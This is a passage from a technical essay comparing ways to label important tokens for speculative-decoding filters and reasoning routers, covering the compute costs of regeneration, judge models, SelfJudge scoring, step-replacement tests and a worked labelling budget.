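- For the 1B and 8B models on one GPU, 7,470 × 65.6 seconds = 136 hours, and 136 × $2 = $272, or 3.6 cents per problem.

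Sun and colleagues used the smaller pair to compare filters trained on the two kinds of label. Regenerated labels for the same 2,000 problems would have taken about 36 hours and cost $73 at the assumed price. With models this small, the saving is about $60, which is a weak reason to accept a worse filter.

The GPU hours for the larger pair may also overstate what an efficient system needs. The API run used a far larger target model but cost perhaps 11 cents per problem, compared with 72 cents for the 70B model at the assumed price. Garipov and colleagues point out that API servers process many requests together and run optimised code.

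Labelling is done once, so the compute it takes matters less the more the filter is used. Garipov and colleagues ran the 8B and 70B pair on four GPUs. At a setting that barely changed accuracy, the filter raised the speed from 72.3 to 80.6 tokens per second, which saves 1.7 GPU seconds on a 300-token answer. At that rate, it takes 5.7 million answers to recover the 2,700 GPU hours used for labelling. A looser setting, which lost about two points of accuracy, would recover them after 1.8 million. A large provider can reach those volumes, but a team with little traffic can't and would do better with the label-free KL rule.

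### Why long answers are expensive to test

AutoJudge regenerates the rest of the answer at every mismatch. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and a share *r* of them are mismatches. The search then runs about *rL* tests, each of which writes *L*/2 tokens on average, for a total of

*rL*² / 2

Doubling the length of the answer therefore quadruples the work. For a 300-token answer with 17 mismatches, the tests write about 2,550 tokens.

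Reasoning models write much longer answers. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected mathematical answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared its token choices with those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The answers averaged about 4,900 tokens and 332 mismatches. Continuing the answer to its end from each mismatch would take about 820,000 tokens per answer, or 40% of what Qwen3-Max used for all 2,000 of its solutions. The tests within one answer also have to run in order, because each starts from the text left by the earlier ones.

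An annotator model reads the answer once and copies it once, so the compute it uses grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Most mixed procedures are designed to bring compute closer to that level while still testing at least some of the labels.

### A model that compares whole answers

One mixed procedure keeps all the regeneration and uses a model only to compare the results. Garipov and colleagues tried this on two tasks without a checkable answer, trivia questions from TriviaQA and creative writing. Llama 3.1 8B regenerated the text after each draft token, and a judge model compared the new response with the current one. If the judge rated the new response worse, the search labelled the token important.

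The method worked on TriviaQA, where the resulting filter beat ordinary speculative decoding. It failed on creative writing, where over 70% of the mismatches counted as important, which left little room for a speedup. The judge's labels were also inconsistent on creative writing. Garipov and colleagues had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and taken a majority vote over three runs because their first judge's labels often changed between runs.

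They blame the subjectivity of creative writing, but the search itself may have contributed. It replaces the current response only with one that the judge considers at least as good, so the current response becomes harder to beat. Suppose that no token matters, every regenerated story is equally good on average, and a perfectly consistent judge never declares a tie. Each new story then has to beat the best one so far. On average, the search would label 71% of the tested tokens important after five tests and 85% after 17. This would affect short factual answers less because many of them would tie.

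The question put to the judge probably matters as well. Yoon and colleagues built a similar version of AutoJudge for a general set of instructions, but they asked their judge whether the two responses had the same meaning rather than which was better. Their published counts suggest that the judge labeled about 98% of the substitutions harmless for a Llama model and nearly all of them harmless for a Qwen model. A filter has as little to learn from such labels as from those of a judge that rejects most substitutions.

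### Continuing only to the end of the sentence

Fu and colleagues shorten the continuation instead. Their system isn't speculative decoding. The small model writes the answer, and a trained router hands single tokens to the large model when the small model's choice would change the reasoning. The router needs much the same labels as a token filter. Fu and colleagues find the mismatches in the large model's answers as AutoJudge does, then label each one in two steps:

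1. The program inserts the small model's token and the large model continues to the end of the sentence. The original answer already contains the other version of the sentence.
2. Qwen2.5-72B compares the two sentences and decides whether the difference changes the meaning, reasoning or conclusion.

The program therefore tests every mismatch, but only over one sentence, which the model then judges. In the shirt problem, for example, once the large model has continued "Overall" with "the price goes down 10% and up 10%, so nothing changes", a judge can easily see how that sentence differs from one beginning with "First".

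The weakness is that the large model cannot correct itself in a later sentence, so "10% of 20 is 3." would count as a divergence even if the next sentence fixed it. This probably helps explain why 46% of the mismatches counted as divergent, compared with 20% for AutoJudge on GSM8K, although the models and tasks also differed.

Labelling 7.6 million tokens took 448 GPU hours: 280 for the large model's original answers, 56 for the continuations and 112 for the comparisons. Excluding the original answers, testing each of the 815,000 mismatches took about 0.7 GPU seconds. AutoJudge with a 70B model takes about 75 GPU seconds per mismatch, if that run produced the usual 130,000 mismatches. Judging the sentences took twice as much GPU time as generating them, so a smaller judge would save more time than a shorter continuation.

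The labels were good enough to be useful. Fu and colleagues applied the labelling procedure directly, without a router, to 17 competition problems that the large model could solve, and the mixed system solved 16. On the full set of competition problems, the system solved 55% with a router trained on the divergent tokens. With a router trained on all mismatches, it solved only 40%, even though it used the large model slightly more often. The large model alone solved 57%. The comparison model's judgements therefore made the labels much more useful than a plain list of mismatches, but Fu and colleagues didn't train a router on fully regenerated labels, so we don't know how stopping early affected accuracy.

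### Scoring a substitution without writing anything

SelfJudge, the method from Yoon and colleagues, generates no continuation at all. It puts the draft token into the target model's answer, leaves the following words as they were, and asks how much less probable the target model finds the result. The score is

log [*P*(new token) / *P*(old token)] + log [*P*(next words | new token) / *P*(next words | old token)]

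where the next words are the 20 tokens that follow in the original answer. A token is acceptable if its score is above a cutoff.

In one invented example, "drops" replaces "falls". The target model assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and the words that follow are equally likely after either, so the score is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.7. In another, "3" replaces "2". Their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.9, and the words that follow, about a price of $18, are a tenth as likely after "3", so the score is log(0.02/0.9) + log(0.1) = −3.8 − 2.3 = −6.1. A cutoff of −3 would accept "drops" and reject "3".

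Here the target model is the judge, and the procedure doesn't check its verdict against a final answer. But Yoon and colleagues used regeneration to set the cutoff. They ran AutoJudge on 100 GSM8K problems and looked at the scores of the tokens that changed the answer, aiming for a cutoff high enough to reject all of them. The formula they print uses the 10th percentile of these scores, which would accept most of the tokens. They presumably meant the 90th percentile, which would still accept about a tenth.

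On the same kind of GPU, SelfJudge produced 69,432 labels in 8 hours (0.4 seconds per label), and AutoJudge produced 14,896 in 82 hours (20 seconds per label). The table shows the average number of accepted tokens, with the task score in brackets. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Task | Ordinary speculative decoding | AutoJudge | SelfJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.14 (80.7) | 11.63 (78.4) | 11.29 (80.5) |
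| MATH-500 | 9.98 (45.4) | 13.12 (40.6) | 12.78 (42.2) |
| MMLU | 4.36 (65.0) | 5.15 (63.1) | 6.38 (62.7) |
| News summaries | 4.35 (64.6) | 4.74 (64.5) | 6.05 (63.9) |

On both mathematics sets, SelfJudge kept more accuracy at nearly the same number of accepted tokens. This is the best evidence so far that labels made without regeneration can compete with AutoJudge in speculative decoding. However, the comparison also reflects a difference in training data, since SelfJudge had almost five times as many labels, including some on general instructions that weren't in the AutoJudge filter's training data. Still, a major advantage of a method that needs less compute is that it can produce more labels. With a 70B target model, Yoon and colleagues couldn't finish the AutoJudge run in the time they had, while SelfJudge produced 53,318 labels.

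SelfJudge and Qwen3-Max both avoid regeneration. SelfJudge has two advantages over an outside annotator that reads a finished draft. It uses the target model's own probabilities, and it scores exactly the tokens that the filter will judge.

### Proposing a place and testing only that place

Another way to save compute is to let a model choose where to test. Yang, Bai and colleagues did this in *InT* (2026) to help a small model learn from problems it couldn't solve. The model compared its own wrong solution with a reference solution, named the first wrong step and wrote a replacement for that step alone. It then continued from the replacement, and the final answers showed whether the correction had helped.

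The first test used 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model made 32 new attempts from each starting point.

| Starting point | Correct attempts (%) | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the original wrong step | 0.07 | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.07 | 31 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17 | 47 |
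| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56 | 80 |
| After a replacement written by a 30B model with the reference solution | 2.87 | 101 |

Removing the wrong step had almost no effect, because the model usually went wrong again. Testing a proposed location therefore also requires a good replacement for the step. Testing a single proposed step takes 32 attempts. Testing each step in turn would take more than 1,600 to reach a typical error, because over 60% of first errors in this kind of solution came after the 50th step.

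A successful attempt is good evidence that the replacement helped, but weaker evidence that the original step caused the failure. The replacement may contain an idea from the reference solution that would have helped elsewhere too. Yang, Bai and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, which removes only the most obvious kind of hint. A failed test is even weaker evidence. If each attempt at a corrected solution had a 1.56% chance of success, all 32 would fail 60% of the time.

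Researchers who study failing agents divide the work in the same way. In *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a coach model proposes a different action for a simulated robot. The program restores the simulator to the moment before the original action, tries the proposal and records whether the robot succeeds. The proposal never becomes a label without this test. In *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), an analysis agent first compares failed and successful runs, and the system replays a decision only if the comparison leaves the cause unclear. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) relies on testing alone, resampling a step and measuring how the outcomes change.

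Some procedures called "tests" rely on a model's judgement. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model propose replacement steps, and on GSM8K and programming tasks it checks them by running them. It can't rerun web-browsing tasks, so a model predicts whether the changed run would have succeeded. Labels based on these predictions have the same weakness as any other label made by reading.

Testing also protects against annotators who are right for the wrong reason. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step scores 67–96% on existing collections of agent failures, but scores only about chance on the failures where a replay confirms the decisive step. Its own benchmark counts a diagnosis as correct if the corrected step makes the agent succeed, so an annotator can get credit for a valid repair that the original labellers didn't choose.

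### People who correct single tokens

A person can also label the tokens instead of a strong model. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which an annotator reads until the first unsuitable token, then picks one of the generating model's 20 most likely alternatives or types a correction. The model rewrites everything after that point, so the annotator immediately sees where the correction leads and can continue reading from there.

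In a small trial with three annotators and 21 image descriptions, the median time per description was 330 seconds, compared with 681 for editing by hand. The means were closer, at 516 and 711 seconds. Correcting the first mention of an error often removed later repetitions, which someone editing by hand has to find one by one. In regular use, annotators made 388,000 corrections in about 23,000 hours, or three and a half minutes per correction. That time also produced finished answers to train on, so labeling alone accounts for only part of it.

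Yang, Liu and colleagues then tested whether models could do the annotators' job. GPT-6 did best, locating the exact first error in 24.5% of the unacceptable responses. People also often disagreed about the position. When four of them corrected the same 21 responses, pairs chose the same position only 31% of the time. GPT-6's false alarms are a greater concern, because it left only 17% of the acceptable responses alone. Further tests could remove these false alarms if each test required few resources. Nobody has yet trained a model on the tool's corrections and measured the benefit.

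### A worked budget

For a token filter, these ideas suggest a procedure in which a model picks out a few suspicious mismatches in each answer, regeneration tests them, and a random sample of the remaining mismatches shows what the model missed. In the illustrative budget below, the share of harmful tokens and the cost per test come from the AutoJudge figures, but the annotator's success rate is invented.

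In a hypothetical set of 2,000 GSM8K problems, each solution has 17 mismatches, where the draft model's token differs from the target model's. Of these 34,000 mismatches, 6,800 change the answer. The annotator sees the target model's solution and the draft model's alternative at each mismatch, and picks four per problem to test. Testing these 8,000 by regeneration shows that 4,500 change the answer.

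That leaves 26,000 mismatches that the annotator didn't nominate. The researcher tests 1,300 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 115 change the answer. Since the sample is one in 20, the annotator missed an estimated 115 × 20 = 2,300 harmful tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,900 to 2,700. It therefore found about 66% of the harmful tokens, and almost certainly between 62% and 71%. Even if the sample had contained no harmful tokens, there could still be as many as 60 among the 26,000.

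At 75 GPU seconds per test, the costs with a 70B target model compare as follows:

| | Test everything | Nominate, test and sample | Test everything on fewer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 2,000 | 2,000 | 547 |
| Mismatches tested | 34,000 | 9,300 | 9,300 |
| GPU hours | 708 | 194 | 194 |
| Harmful tokens found | 6,800 | 4,615 | 1,860 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same amount of compute. Nomination finds about two and a half times as many harmful tokens, which are the scarce examples in the training data. If the annotator had chosen no better than chance, the advantage would disappear.

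Each of the 1,300 sampled tokens can count 20 times in training, which restores the right proportions. The untested mismatches should stay out of the training data, since labeling them all harmless would be wrong for about 2,300 of them. The sample also shows which kinds of token the annotator overlooks. If many of the 115 overlooked tokens are opening words like "Overall", the next round can test more of those.

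In a real run, each harmless swap that the search keeps would change the later text, so the annotator would have to reread it. With about 4,700 harmless swaps, the rereading would add roughly $23 at Qwen3-Max's price. The search would also leave the target model's own tokens in most of the untested places, making it easier for the target model to recover from a bad swap. The procedure would therefore find fewer harmful tokens than a full search. Running the full search on a few dozen of the same problems would show how many fewer.
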